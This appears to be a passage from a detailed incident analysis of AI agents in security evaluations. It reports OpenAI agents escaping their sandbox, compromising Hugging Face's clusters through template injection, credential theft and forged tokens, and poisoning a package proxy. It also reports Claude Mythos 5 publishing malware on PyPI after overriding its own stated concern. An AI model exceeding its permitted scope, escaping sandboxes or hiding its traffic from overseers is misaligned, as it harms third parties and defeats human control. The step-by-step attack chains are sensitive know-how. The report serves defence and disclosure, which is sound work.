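The HDF Group plans something similar, an "untrusted-file profile" that denies access to outside resources by default. If programmers must select the profile themselves, it will protect only those who already know about the danger. Turning off external storage for everyone would protect more services, but scientists who rely on it would have to change their programs, and some old programs would stop working until someone updated them.

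### Expressions in a dataset's description

The agents executed code through fsspec, a Python library that lets programs use the same commands to read files from many kinds of storage, such as local disks, cloud services and compressed archives. The beginning of a file's address determines which part of fsspec handles it.

One of these parts, ReferenceFileSystem, uses a descriptor, a list of where each piece of a dataset is stored. An entry might point to 8,000 bytes of a climate archive, starting at byte 40,000. This lets a researcher use pieces of many large archives as if they were one dataset, without copying anything.

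Such lists can contain millions of nearly identical entries, so the format allows templates. The author can give an expression from which the program calculates the positions, instead of writing out each one. ReferenceFileSystem passes these expressions to Jinja2, a template engine that programmers mostly use to insert names and other details into web pages.

Jinja2 is safe in its normal setting if the programmer writes the template and strangers supply only the values that go into it. If a shop's website has the template "Dear [name]", a customer who enters something strange as a name will just see it on the page. But Hugging Face's workers accepted whole descriptors from strangers, including the templates. A Jinja2 expression can look up the properties of Python objects, and from almost any object a chain of properties leads to functions for running commands. Someone who can write the expression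 can therefore run code, which is called template injection.

According to Hatagale, the agents put their expression in a field that was supposed to contain a number. Checking that the field contained a number would have stopped them, but only if the check came before Jinja2 evaluated the expression, because evaluating it runs the command whatever the result looks like.

The worker, like Diffusers, separated its safety check from the action that the check was meant to control. Hacktron's *How an OpenAI Model Hacked Hugging Face* reconstructs the flaw from Hugging Face's changes to its public code. The worker checked whether a file belonged to the dataset's own repository, but only after setting up whichever kind of storage the address specified. Setting up a ReferenceFileSystem includes evaluating its templates, so the expression could run before the check did.

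Hugging Face fixed the flaw by limiting the workers to the five kinds of fsspec storage they needed. ReferenceFileSystem was not among them, so a worker now rejects an address of that kind before it reads the descriptor. The company also added automatic tests to catch the flaw if a later change reintroduces it.

Hugging Face could instead have used Jinja2's sandboxed mode, which blocks access to dangerous properties. This would have preserved the feature, but it depends on Jinja2's developers having thought of every route to a dangerous function. They fixed one escape in December 2024 and another in March 2025. Removing the feature was the better choice because the preview service did not need it. Hugging Face's change applies only to its own workers, so other services that accept descriptors from strangers need their own fix.

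Template injection is also more reliable for an attacker than many other flaws, because the same expression should work on every machine that runs the same software. OpenAI reports that an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol later reproduced the attack and ran code on a different worker.

### Memory errors in file parsers

A parser is the part of a program that turns a file's bytes into usable data. Parsers for large scientific files are often written in C or C++. These languages are fast partly because they do not automatically check whether a program stays inside the memory it has reserved, so the programmer has to write those checks.

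A file usually includes the length of each of its parts. Suppose a header lists an array's length as 1,000 entries when the file contains only ten. A parser that relies on the header will read the ten entries and then whatever is next to them in memory, which is called an over-read. If the program then displays the array, it also displays the neighbouring data.

OpenAI reports that on 11 July an agent used a second HDF5 technique, unrelated to external storage, to cause an over-read in a Hugging Face worker. The worker returned a limited part of its heap, the memory where a program keeps data it creates while running. The agent did this after another agent had confirmed that the template injection would work and shortly before the first command ran.

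An over-read gives an attacker less control than external storage, because the attacker cannot choose a file and gets only the memory next to the array. That memory can still be valuable. In 2014, Heartbleed, an over-read in the encryption library OpenSSL, let anyone on the internet retrieve up to 64 kilobytes of a server's memory per request, and researchers used it to obtain private encryption keys. An over-read does not run code, but it can reveal where a program keeps its data in memory. An attacker who can also exploit a flaw that overwrites memory can use this information to take control of the program.

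The defence that the library behaved as documented would not apply to an over-read, since no file format is meant to return neighbouring memory. Heber's article does not mention the over-read. It describes what The HDF Group knew on 30 July, almost four weeks before OpenAI published its report. OpenAI's description of the episode does not identify the faulty code, which could be in the HDF5 library or in the software that Hugging Face uses around it. The description also gives no vulnerability number and does not mention a repair, so other users of HDF5 cannot tell from it whether they are exposed.

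The most direct way to fix an over-read is to check every length in the file against the amount of data actually present. Developers look for missing checks by fuzzing, or feeding a parser millions of slightly damaged files and recording which ones make it malfunction. Rewriting the parser in a language that checks memory automatically, such as Rust, prevents most such errors, but this is a large job for a format as old and complicated as HDF5. Many services will have to keep using parsers that probably contain undiscovered errors, which is a strong reason to run those parsers with access to very little else.

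### How the file read helped the later attack

The file read gave the agents the worker's secrets and its source code. According to OpenAI's account, the secrets were useful even before anyone combined them with code execution. Agents in other runs repeated the technique, and one of the recovered credentials was posted on the message board. An agent in a separate run later used that credential to request more environment data through Hugging Face's public interface, and obtained a working pair of keys to the company's cloud storage.

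The source code probably helped in a different way. To exploit the template flaw, an agent had to know that the worker would accept a descriptor and would evaluate the templates before checking the address. It could learn both facts from the code and then rehearse the attack on a copy. OpenAI's sequence of events fits this explanation. An agent first confirmed that an expression could cause a command to run, without running one, and an agent used the method on a worker soon afterwards.

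But this inference calls for caution, because Hugging Face develops the software for its dataset workers in public, which is why Hacktron could study the fixes. The agents could have read most of that code without breaking in. They would mainly have learned from the worker's copy which version was running and whether it differed from the public one. According to Hacktron, the template attack also required only the ability to upload a dataset, which the agents already had, and no stolen production secrets.

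The file read may have contributed most by attracting more agents, since most of those on the message board joined the attack only after the file read had succeeded. Hundreds of agents were then looking for a way to run code on a machine whose settings they could already see. Without the file read, the template flaw would still have been there, but the agents might have taken longer to find it.

### Two accounts of how the agents got in

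Hugging Face's two accounts agree on the template injection but differ on the second method of entry. In its notice of 16 July, Hugging Face named a "remote-code dataset loader". According to the summary of its later timeline, which Schneier quotes, the second method was the HDF5 file read, and both methods targeted the same loader. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile because a remote-code loader runs a publisher's program, while the file read ran no code.

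The later account is better supported. Hugging Face had studied the agents' records for eleven more days when it gave that account, and OpenAI, which had its own logs, reports the same two methods in the same order. The HDF Group also describes the file read in detail. These sources are not fully independent, because the two companies worked together on the timeline and Heber was summarising other people's investigation. Hacktron's reading of the public code is a separate check, but it covers only the template injection.

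The timeline replaces one method in the earlier notice with another. Elastic, a company that sells security monitoring software, treats this as a clarification, and the summary does not explain the change. Hugging Face published the notice three days after the last recorded action, when it was still assessing the damage, and may have misjudged how the worker's secrets got out. "Remote-code dataset loader" may also have been a loose name for the part of the worker that accepted fsspec descriptors. In that case, the notice listed two parts of the template attack separately and left out the file read.

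An old-style loading script is the least likely explanation. The datasets library had dropped support for such scripts a year earlier, so a worker could have run one only with an outdated version of the library or separate code for running them. During its investigation, Hugging Face may also have found and closed a weakness of this kind that the agents had not used.

The first description shaped the early coverage. *Hugging Face Hacked* (Chizhik, 2026) reported on 21 July that the agents had entered through two code-execution paths, both built as convenience features. It concluded that anyone who processes outside data needs the same controls as for a CI runner, a server that automatically builds and tests code. The advice is still sound, since external storage is also a convenience feature and such controls can limit which files a worker can read. But a team that used the notice to check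 its own systems would have looked for scripts and templates, and could have left HDF5 external storage enabled.

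## From one compromised worker to several clusters

At 16:07 UTC on 11 July, an agent ran its first command on one of Hugging Face's dataset workers. Less than 13 hours later, according to OpenAI, the agents had administrative access across several Hugging Face clusters. They got it through lateral movement, using the access found on one system to enter others. noze identifies three techniques they used inside Hugging Face and notes that all three depended on identities, not exploits.

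In a Kubernetes cluster, programs run in pods, each made up of one or more containers. Many pods share a node, the machine they run on, but each pod is supposed to see only its own files and processes. Programs identify themselves to the cluster through service accounts, and an administrator sets what each account is allowed to do. The cluster keeps passwords and keys in objects called secrets.

The table lists the main steps. The times 19:53 and 22:43 come from noze's retelling of Hugging Face's timeline, and the others come from OpenAI's technical report.

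| Time (UTC) | Access gained | Condition that allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July, 09:41 | Permission to upload datasets | Working user tokens were in a public dataset |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Secrets from a worker's environment | The process that opened strangers' files also held the company's credentials |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Commands on one worker | The worker evaluated templates written by strangers |
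| 11 July, 17:58 | Cloud credentials from several workers | Workers could request the credentials of the machine they ran on |
| 11 July, 19:53 | Root on a production node | The machine's identity could obtain tokens for more powerful programs |
| 11 July, 20:18 | A key to the company's private network | The key was in a secret that the agents could read |
| 11 July, 22:43 | Administrator rights in several clusters | A shared account had full rights by mistake |
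| 12 July, 09:50 | Forged tokens for internal storage | The signing key was in the cluster's secrets |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Private source code | Keys to the network and the code were both in the cluster's secrets |

### From a worker to its machine

Cloud providers run a metadata service, an internal address where a rented machine can get temporary credentials, so engineers don't have to store permanent passwords on it. But unless engineers block access to the service, any program on the machine can get the same credentials. Hugging Face's pods could reach the service, and according to noze, Hugging Face blocked this access across the cluster only after the incident.

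The node's credentials had limited rights. One agent using GPT-5.6 Sol obtained a set and could read details of its own node and pod, but the cluster denied its requests for wider listings and for secrets. Other agents used the node's identity to get more powerful credentials. Kubernetes lets a node request service account tokens for the programs running on it, because the node has to supply those tokens to the programs. An agent that could pass as the node could therefore request the tokens too, including some with far wider rights than a dataset worker's.

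With this access, an agent got into a privileged pod, which can use the machine's own files and processes, and became root, the account that can do anything on the machine. OpenAI says the agent entered a privileged workload, while noze says it created a privileged pod. With so many agents at work, both may have happened. A rule against creating privileged pods would have stopped only the method noze describes.

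The agents were also using the template attack to take over more workers. An agent wrote a small control program for compromised workers to download and run. Every five seconds, the program checked a public Hugging Face dataset for new commands, ran any it found and uploaded the results to the same dataset. This let the agents control the workers without connecting to them directly.

OpenAI says agents ran code on 41 workers. noze reports that the agents also built a self-restarting fleet across eleven nodes. These figures are compatible, because one node can run several workers, but they don't show how many machines the agents fully controlled. OpenAI confirms root access on at least one production node.

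### One account with rights in many clusters

Hugging Face used an access-management tool to connect to its clusters. A compromised worker's service account could read a secret belonging to the connector that linked the tool to the clusters. A provisioning error had put the connector's account in a group that has full rights in a Kubernetes cluster.

The agents needed both mistakes. If the worker had been unable to read the secret, they could not have used the connector's excessive rights from there, and stealing the credential would have gained them less if the connector had held only the rights it needed.

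noze puts the resulting administrator access at 22:43. OpenAI places the theft of the credential shortly before midnight and its use around midnight. Two agents may have done the same thing an hour apart, or the companies may have recorded different moments in one sequence.

The credential let an agent list about 54 Kubernetes destinations. OpenAI describes this as "read-only inventory access", so it doesn't mean that 54 clusters were compromised. Agents later created a privileged pod in one connected cluster and another pod in a second, so they could make changes in at least those two. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the other destinations they entered. Later in its account of the compromise, OpenAI refers to "multiple" clusters, but its opening summary is more cautious and mentions administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster and a privileged pod in another.

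OpenAI says the agents took 13 hours to get from the first command on a worker to administrative and host-level access across clusters, which means they had that access by about 05:00 on 12 July. By noze's times, the agents were faster, with root on a node after 3 hours and 46 minutes and administrator rights in several clusters after 6 hours and 36 minutes.

### The private network and the source code

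A virtual private network (VPN) lets approved devices communicate as if they were on a company's internal network. The agents found a key among the cluster's secrets that let them enroll new devices in Hugging Face's VPN. noze reports that they enrolled the compromised node at 21:23 on 11 July. The next evening they enrolled the CyberGym application on Modal, which until then had no direct route into Hugging Face's network.

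The key had permissions meant for build automation. According to noze, it let the agents reach 181 devices over the network, though not necessarily log in to them.

Hugging Face protected its source code with network restrictions and a login. The agents used the VPN to get past the network restrictions and a private key from another secret to access the repositories. Both protections depended on credentials in the cluster's secrets, so an intruder who could read those secrets could get past both. The agents downloaded four private repositories, including the full edit history of at least one, and also altered a private repository.

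The secrets also included a key for signing tokens. Some of Hugging Face's services accept a token if it has the company's digital signature, so the agents could forge their own. They used a forged token to download the 731-megabyte CyberGym file from a user's account. Revoking a stolen token makes it useless, but someone with the signing key can make another, so the company has to replace the key.

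Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face's access controls denied 84 operations against stores of credentials and cluster keys. But the agents got into one secret object that contained 136 keys. According to OpenAI, by the afternoon of 12 July they had credentials for production databases and Hugging Face's messaging platform, along with dozens of keys to other companies' services.

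### What Hugging Face says was untouched

The agents read far less customer content than this access might suggest. Hugging Face says they accessed no customer content except the five datasets apparently connected with the two tests. According to the summary Schneier quotes, the only customer records they read were operational metadata about searches on the dataset server. The company found no effect on Spaces, the applications that users host on the platform, or on other customer-facing models, datasets or packages.

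"Customer content" does not include Hugging Face's own material, such as the four code repositories. The agents also read an internal database belonging to the dataset server. According to noze, they never wrote to it, and network records rule out bulk copying. Dubach adds that the finding about writes covers the nodes Hugging Face examined, and that some data could still have left the database without bulk copying.

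OpenAI's later report describes agents reading rows from private datasets, including ten protected rows from a model-evaluation dataset. OpenAI doesn't identify these datasets, so it's unclear whether they are among the five that Hugging Face counted.

The figure also leaves out who else could have obtained the data. One agent encrypted a private 16-megabyte CyberGym archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. Another copied private data into a public repository. The monitoring service described in SC Media automatically collected stolen files from two such repositories, with much of their content intact.

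Hugging Face's findings are still useful, because they rest on records of what the agents did. Administrator access would have allowed the agents to do much more, but they were focused on two security tests and had little reason to read unrelated customers' files. The main uncertainty is whether the records are complete. The agents had encoded much of their traffic, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only 25% of the exposed secrets that decoding the traffic with the agents' key later revealed. The later search may also have missed some.

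### What the 17,600 actions include

Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions, mainly by matching log entries from Modal to shell commands (text instructions to a computer's operating system) and to submissions to the test. Investigators then sorted the actions into about 6,280 groups, an average of 2.8 actions each. Hugging Face calls these groups "clusters", but they are unrelated to Kubernetes clusters.

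noze gives the timeline's totals for each day:

| Day | Actions | Share | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | 21% | Leaving OpenAI's sandbox and setting up a command channel |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 6% | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 44% | Entering Hugging Face and spreading through its clusters |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 22% | Using stolen credentials and reaching source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | 6% | Copying data, keeping access and cleaning up |

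These figures add up to 17,613. Dubach reports the same sum for the daily totals in Hugging Face's timeline, but of these two secondary accounts, only noze lists the individual days.

At least 4,914 of the 17,600 actions, or 28%, came before the break-in at Hugging Face, although news reports often present all of them as part of it. Those 4,914 date from 9 and 10 July, and the agents did not get anything out of a worker until 04:38 on 11 July. At most 12,699 actions can have come after that, and the true number is lower if any of the actions on 11 July came before 04:38.

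In other ways the count is too low. Hugging Face could not see what the agents did inside OpenAI's network, and some of their activity bypassed the application on Modal. In one case OpenAI described, an agent retrieved credentials through a website that takes screenshots of other pages. The count also seems to exclude the control program's routine traffic. A program that checks for commands every five seconds makes 17,280 checks a day, so one worker running for a day would have made up almost the entire total.

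Hugging Face writes that "most actions went nowhere", in a passage reproduced by skybrian, and Fortune reports that most of them failed. Neither gives a percentage. The two descriptions differ slightly, because a command can run without error and still reveal nothing useful. Dubach mentions 84 denied operations, which are only 0.5% of the total, so refusals by those controls explain very little of the failure. The total number of actions is a poor measure of the damage, though it is a reasonable measure of how busy the agents were.

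### Could a human attacker have done the same?

Hugging Face argues that a capable human could have done the same, because the flaws were familiar: unsafe dataset processing, exposed cloud metadata, overly broad access and long-lived credentials. SANS Internet Storm Center likewise considers the speed and autonomy new, but not the techniques.

The evidence supports Hugging Face's view for the part of the attack inside its own systems. An experienced intruder who controlled a worker would look for credentials in its environment and try the metadata service early. The connector's excessive rights were a configuration mistake that anyone with the right credential could have exploited. Hugging Face's view is also more credible because it embarrasses the company, which could have blamed an unprecedented attacker instead. OpenAI concludes that agents can defeat "hardened production environments",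 but that description fits poorly with an environment where a worker could read a credential for many clusters.

The claim covers only part of the campaign. Before they reached Hugging Face, the agents had to escape OpenAI's sandbox through previously unknown flaws in the package proxy. Human researchers also find such flaws, but doing so takes more skill than using a password left in a worker's settings.

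The importance of speed is harder to judge. Reaching root in under four hours and several clusters in under seven is quick, but a skilled human team that already controlled a worker could plausibly do the same. The sources contain no comparison with human intruders in a similar network. The case that speed mattered is stronger for the repetitive work. Hugging Face notes that the agents used short-lived environments that each started from scratch, and that the agents rebuilt their tools and carried on each time.

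The number of actions was large, but people could have matched it. The busiest day averaged 5.3 actions a minute. An ordinary scanning program can make far more requests than that, but it follows a fixed plan. Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* similarly contrasts traditional malware, which usually follows set instructions, with the agents, which changed tactics when something failed.

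If a person needed two minutes to read each result and choose the next action, the 17,600 actions would take about 590 hours. Finishing in four and a half days would require five or six people working at all times, or about sixteen in total across three shifts. A government or a large criminal group could assemble such a team, but would be very unlikely to use it to improve its score on a security exam. Agents make this much effort practical for a minor goal, and therefore for targets that were previously not worth the trouble.

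A skilled person might also have needed far fewer actions. Hugging Face argues that the many failed attempts let the agents try enough routes to find one that worked. That is plausible, but some of the successful steps were obvious, and a good intruder might have tried them early. To test the argument, investigators would have to check whether each successful step depended on something learned from a failure. If few did, the large number of actions would be better evidence of the agents' inefficiency than of their strength.

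The intrusion shows that agents can find and combine ordinary weaknesses across several systems without a person directing each step. A company can no longer count on a mistake staying harmless because finding it would take too much tedious work. But one successful campaign cannot establish Willison's conclusion that the best models, without additional guardrails, "will find an exploit if there is one to be found". OpenAI reports that the agents also made various unsuccessful attacks, and nobody knows how many of those targets had a flaw that the agents missed.

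## Packages, container images and build systems

By 13 July the agents could change Hugging Face's source code, and they had taken over OpenAI's package proxy more than once. Both systems supply software to other machines, so an intruder there could harm people who had nothing to do with the exam. But access alone doesn't harm them. The intruder still has to put something malicious into an artifact (a package, a container image or a piece of source code), and another machine has to run it. A supply-chain compromise can therefore be graded by how far it got:

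- **Altered:** the attacker changes an artifact that others use, or publishes a malicious one where others may pick it up.
- **Delivered:** a machine that the attacker does not control receives the artifact.
- **Ran:** that machine executes the attacker's code.

The response depends on the grade. If an artifact has been altered, its owner can restore it. Once it has been delivered, the owner also has to find and warn everyone who received it, and any machine that ran it has to be treated as compromised. The grades don't measure harm, however. A package that ran on one empty test machine may have done no damage, while an altered image that a thousand servers will fetch tonight needs an immediate response.

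| Case in 2026 | Altered | Delivered | Ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substituted image at OpenAI | Yes | No evidence | No evidence |
| Ruby package at OpenAI | Yes | To the package proxy | On the package proxy |
| Private repository at Hugging Face | On a side branch | To the build system | On the build system |
| Claude's package on PyPI | Yes | Yes | On 15 systems |
| Packages on RubyGems | Yes | To a documentation service | On that service's servers |
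| Open-source project in a UK test | No, the maintainer refused | Not through the project | One person opened it in isolation |

### An image under a trusted name

On 9 July, an agent began trying to pass its evaluation by replacing the program it was supposed to attack. The program ran in a container built from a CyberGym image, which OpenAI's test system could fetch through the package proxy, Artifactory. If the proxy supplied the agent's image instead, the target container would run the agent's code as soon as it started.

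For each image it caches, the proxy determines the source to fetch it from and the name to store it under. OpenAI reports that the agent found a zero-day flaw that made the source and the name refer to different images. The proxy fetched an image that agents had published through the user account at Organization 1, but cached it under the name of the trusted CyberGym image.

The flaw is now listed as CVE-2026-66384 in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. AhnLab's *JFrog Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-66384)* locates it in the part of Artifactory that handles Docker container images.

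OpenAI confirmed that the substitution worked but found no evidence that any workload fetched or ran the image. If the test system had later created or restarted a targeted workload, it could have run the agent's image automatically. OpenAI's description of the attack mentions no check that would have rejected the image, so the attack may have failed only because no targeted workload started after the substitution.

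The direct fix is to determine an image's identity once and use that result for both fetching and storing. A proxy that interprets requests in several places can have other flaws like this one, so the machine that runs the image needs its own way to check that it received the right one.

### Pinning an image by its hash

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, called a hash. The usual function, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash as a given one. Pinning means requesting an image by its hash instead of its name.

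Suppose a tester has inspected an image called "parser-target:1.0" and recorded its hash. An agent then makes the proxy store a different image under that name. To make the example easy to check by hand, let the whole genuine image be "hello" and the agent's image be "Hello".

| | Genuine image | Agent's image |
|---|---|---|
| Name | parser-target:1.0 | parser-target:1.0 |
| Start of SHA-256 hash | 2cf24dba | 185f8db3 |
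| Name check | Accepts | Accepts |
| Hash check | Accepts | Rejects |

If the tester's machine requests the image by name, the proxy returns "Hello" under that name and the machine runs it. If the machine requests the image by hash, it hashes whatever arrives, gets 185f8db3 instead of the expected 2cf24dba, and does not start the image. The check happens on the tester's machine, so it works even if the agent fully controls the proxy.

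A container image's hash covers its manifest, which lists the image's layers and their hashes, so changing any layer changes the image's hash. An attacker who tried a trillion images a second for a billion years would have about a 3 in 10^49 chance of matching the original hash.

Pinning works only if the recorded hash is correct. A tester who downloaded the image for the first time after the substitution and then pinned it would have pinned the agent's version. An attacker who can edit the list of hashes can replace the correct one. Pinning also delays security updates, because somebody has to approve the new hash of each updated image. A matching hash shows only that the image hasn't changed, so it gives no protection if the original was malicious.

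### Separate caches

OpenAI had given many test runs the same credential for the proxy, so one run could access files that another had left there. A separate cache for each run would keep a poisoned image away from the other runs, but it would not have been enough in this case because the agent's goal was to poison the image for its own target. The target's images also have to come from a store that the agent cannot change, even indirectly by making a proxy fetch something.

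Shared caches also preserve material left by earlier intruders. On 19 July, agents using another unreleased OpenAI model found key material and code for forging tokens that earlier agents had left in parts of the cache readable without logging in. The new agents used them to create an administrator token and regain control of the proxy. Deleting each run's cache when the run ended would have removed this material.

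The drawback is extra traffic and storage. If 20,000 runs each download a two-gigabyte image, they transfer 40 terabytes. A tester can avoid most of this by giving every run read-only access to one shared store and a small private cache for anything new. An attacker who altered the shared store would reach every run, so that store needs its own hash checks. After the incident, OpenAI removed Artifactory from this research environment.

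### A Ruby package that ran on the proxy

On 13 July, agents used a package to take over the proxy itself. They uploaded a gem, a Ruby package, to the Organization 1 account and got the proxy to fetch and cache it. They then sent a request that made the proxy read the gem's list of dependencies, the other packages it needs. Artifactory, the proxy software, rebuilt program objects from that list before checking that this was safe. This is unsafe deserialization, the same class of flaw as loading an untrusted pickle file.

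The agents' code ran on the proxy and obtained the key that Artifactory uses to sign administrator tokens. By the grades above, this was a complete but small supply-chain compromise, because a malicious package reached a machine and ran there. OpenAI describes it as an attack on the proxy, not on the machines that install packages from it.

Companies use package proxies partly to limit their exposure to public registries, but a proxy that reads packages from strangers is exposed to some of the same risk. A proxy could avoid this by storing Ruby gems without opening them, but then it couldn't provide the list of other packages each gem depends on, which a programmer's computer needs before installing the gem.

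The fix is to read dependency lists with a parser that can produce only plain data, such as text and numbers, and to check the result before using it. However, Artifactory handles many package formats, and parsers other than the Ruby one could have similar flaws. Moving the signing key to a separate service would stop an intruder on the proxy from copying it, but the intruder could still use that service to sign tokens until somebody noticed.

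### JFrog's fixes

OpenAI followed coordinated disclosure with JFrog, the maker of Artifactory, reporting flaws privately and giving the company time to prepare a repair before publishing the details. Its first dated report concerned a flaw in how Artifactory renewed login tokens, which had let agents exchange a forged token for a valid one with administrator rights. OpenAI found signs of the takeover on 5 July and reported the flaw the next day. After the July intrusion, it reported the other flaws, helped JFrog reproduce them and checked the patches.

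JFrog released the fixes in Artifactory 7.161.15 and in updates to older versions. According to ToolsLib (2026), the news site BleepingComputer counted eight CVE entries in that release credited to OpenAI's findings. One is a path validation weakness that let a specially prepared archive write files outside its intended folder. Another is an authentication weakness that could give an attacker more access than intended. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-66014* (2026) rates the authentication weakness 8.8 out of 10 for severity, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-66014* credits Amy Burnett of OpenAI with finding it.

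ToolsLib adds that JFrog warns in its release notes of a critical attack if someone chains several of the flaws while anonymous access is on. This setting, which lets people use Artifactory without logging in, is off by default, and JFrog advises against using it in production. OpenAI reported that agents could read parts of the cache anonymously, which suggests that it had allowed at least some anonymous access.

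JFrog says that its cloud customers are already protected and that it has told customers who run their own copies to upgrade. It also praises OpenAI for disclosing the flaws "immediately", which is fair for the token flaw if counting from when OpenAI's staff understood what had happened. But agents began exploiting that flaw on 26 June, ten days before JFrog heard about it, and by 26 May they had used a different Artifactory flaw to reach the internet.

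Coordinated disclosure also relies on the flaw staying secret until the maker has a fix. The agents had shared their methods on their message board and stored files for attacking Artifactory in the Organization 1 account. Some of the material in that account was public until OpenAI began removing it on 20 July. There is no evidence that another attacker learned about the flaws this way, but OpenAI could not promise secrecy as a human researcher could.

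The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) warns of another Artifactory flaw, CVE-2026-82329, which attackers were reportedly exploiting by early September. The flaw affects versions before 7.161.20, including the one that fixed the July flaws, so customers who had installed that version needed to update again. There is no known link between this flaw and OpenAI's agents.

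### A build triggered at Hugging Face

On 13 July, the agents used a stolen key to change one of Hugging Face's private repositories and opened a draft pull request, a proposed change marked as unfinished. The build system, which tests proposed changes automatically, ran their code, which sent a signal over the network. The pull request was closed without being merged, and nothing from it reached a release or a production system.

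The agents' code ran on another company's machine without being shipped to any customer. Build systems make this possible because they run code before anyone has approved it, so that developers can use the test results when deciding whether to approve a change.

How serious this was depends on which secrets the build job could read, and OpenAI's description doesn't list them. If a job holds the password for publishing a package, someone who steals that password can publish a malicious version without getting a change merged. The usual fix is to test proposed changes in a job that has no secrets and publish the finished software from a separate job, which receives a short-lived credential only after someone has approved the change.

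By default, GitHub withholds secrets from tests of changes that outsiders propose from their own copy of a repository. This wouldn't stop an intruder who has stolen a key to the repository itself, because the build system treats the intruder as a member of the team. A company can protect against such an intruder by requiring a second person's approval before any job receives the publishing credential.

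Even then, the publishing job usually runs build tools and packages written by other people, and a malicious one could steal the credential while the job runs. Some tests also need a password, for instance to check that a program can connect to cloud storage. Developers can give those tests the password to an account that contains nothing valuable.

### Signatures and provenance

A pin works for one exact version of an artifact, but a digital signature lets users accept new versions from a publisher they already trust. The publisher signs the artifact's hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

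Publishers then have to guard the private key, sometimes for years. Sigstore, an open-source project, lets them avoid this. After a person signs in with an existing account, or a build job proves which job it is, Sigstore issues a certificate valid for only a few minutes. It also adds the signature to a public log, where publishers can look for signatures they didn't make.

Provenance is signed evidence of where an artifact came from and how it was built. It might link an image's hash to a particular source code version and build service. The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework defines how much users can rely on such evidence. Level 1 of its build requirements requires provenance to exist, and level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign it. Level 3 also requires the service to prevent jobs from influencing one another and to keep its signing key out of reach of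 the job's own steps.

A test system that ran only images signed by CyberGym's publisher would have rejected the agent's image, whatever its name. But the system must specify whose signature it accepts, because an agent can sign its own images. It must also reject images with no signature, which is inconvenient because many publishers still don't sign theirs.

The build episode shows that a malicious release can have accurate provenance. If the agents had got their change merged and Hugging Face had released it, the release could have had valid provenance that correctly named Hugging Face's repository and build service. A rule that accepts only builds from the main branch would exclude a draft like the agents', but it would accept a malicious change once somebody had merged it.

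### Claude's package on PyPI

After OpenAI announced the July intrusion, Anthropic searched its own test records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 published malware on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

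A document in the exercise told new developers to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. Claude expected the fictional company's computers to install any package with that name, so it decided to publish one. It needed an email address to open an account, and a phone number to get the email address. It failed to find money for a phone number, then found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked, and uploaded a malicious package.

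The package was available for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and it ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. Claude's code copied credentials from the scanner, and Claude used them to get into the company's database.

It's unclear how many of the 15 systems belonged to ordinary developers. Claude saw several automated scanners install the package, and few people would install a package they had never heard of. The true number could be higher if Anthropic counted only systems that sent data back to Claude, since a machine that blocks outgoing connections could have run the code unnoticed.

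Neither pinning nor signing would have protected the scanner. The package was new, so there was no earlier hash to compare, and Claude could have signed it truthfully as its publisher. A scanner has to handle suspicious packages, so its owner should keep it away from valuable credentials, as Hugging Face should have done with its dataset workers.

Other companies can protect themselves by registering every package name that appears in their instructions, or by letting developers install only from an approved list. They can also refuse any package less than a day old. That rule would have blocked Claude's package, but it works only if somebody else examines new packages quickly, and it delays urgent security updates unless the company allows exceptions.

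In July, Anthropic considered the incident closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had written that it believed the internet was simulated. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. Its researchers restarted the model from points in the original record and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real didn't meaningfully change what the model did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

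Mythos 5 had also noted early in the exercise that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then dismissed this concern, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. In a simulated version of the exercise, it was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these rates because this version really was a simulation, as the newer models noted before acting.

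### The flood of packages on RubyGems

In May, a flood of malicious packages forced RubyGems, the public registry for Ruby packages, to stop accepting new accounts for four days. In September, a non-profit called the Nightingale Collective published a report attributing the attack to OpenAI's agents. According to the report, the uploads began on 5 May, and agents published more than 2,000 packages on 11 and 12 May. TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* wrongly credits the report to RubyGems.

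Most of what the agents did with these packages was oddly harmless. When someone uploads a package to RubyGems, a separate service called RubyDoc.info automatically builds its documentation. The agents' packages exploited this to run code on RubyDoc.info's servers. The code downloaded documents that were already public from British local government websites, and the agents put them into new packages and uploaded those to RubyGems.

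OpenAI confirmed the agents' involvement. In a statement reproduced in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, it said they had used RubyGems "to access the internet to carry out benign tasks". This may explain the detour, since agents without a direct internet connection could have fetched pages through RubyDoc.info's servers.

The other evidence also points to OpenAI. Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their name or author field, although anyone could have put it there. The agents accessed 49 of the same files as agents that had taken over a little-known wiki, and OpenAI has acknowledged that the wiki agents were its own. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, finds the similarity to the wiki case the most convincing evidence. He is probably right, because coincidence or imitation could more easily explain the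 "oai" labels than a shared target list and methods.

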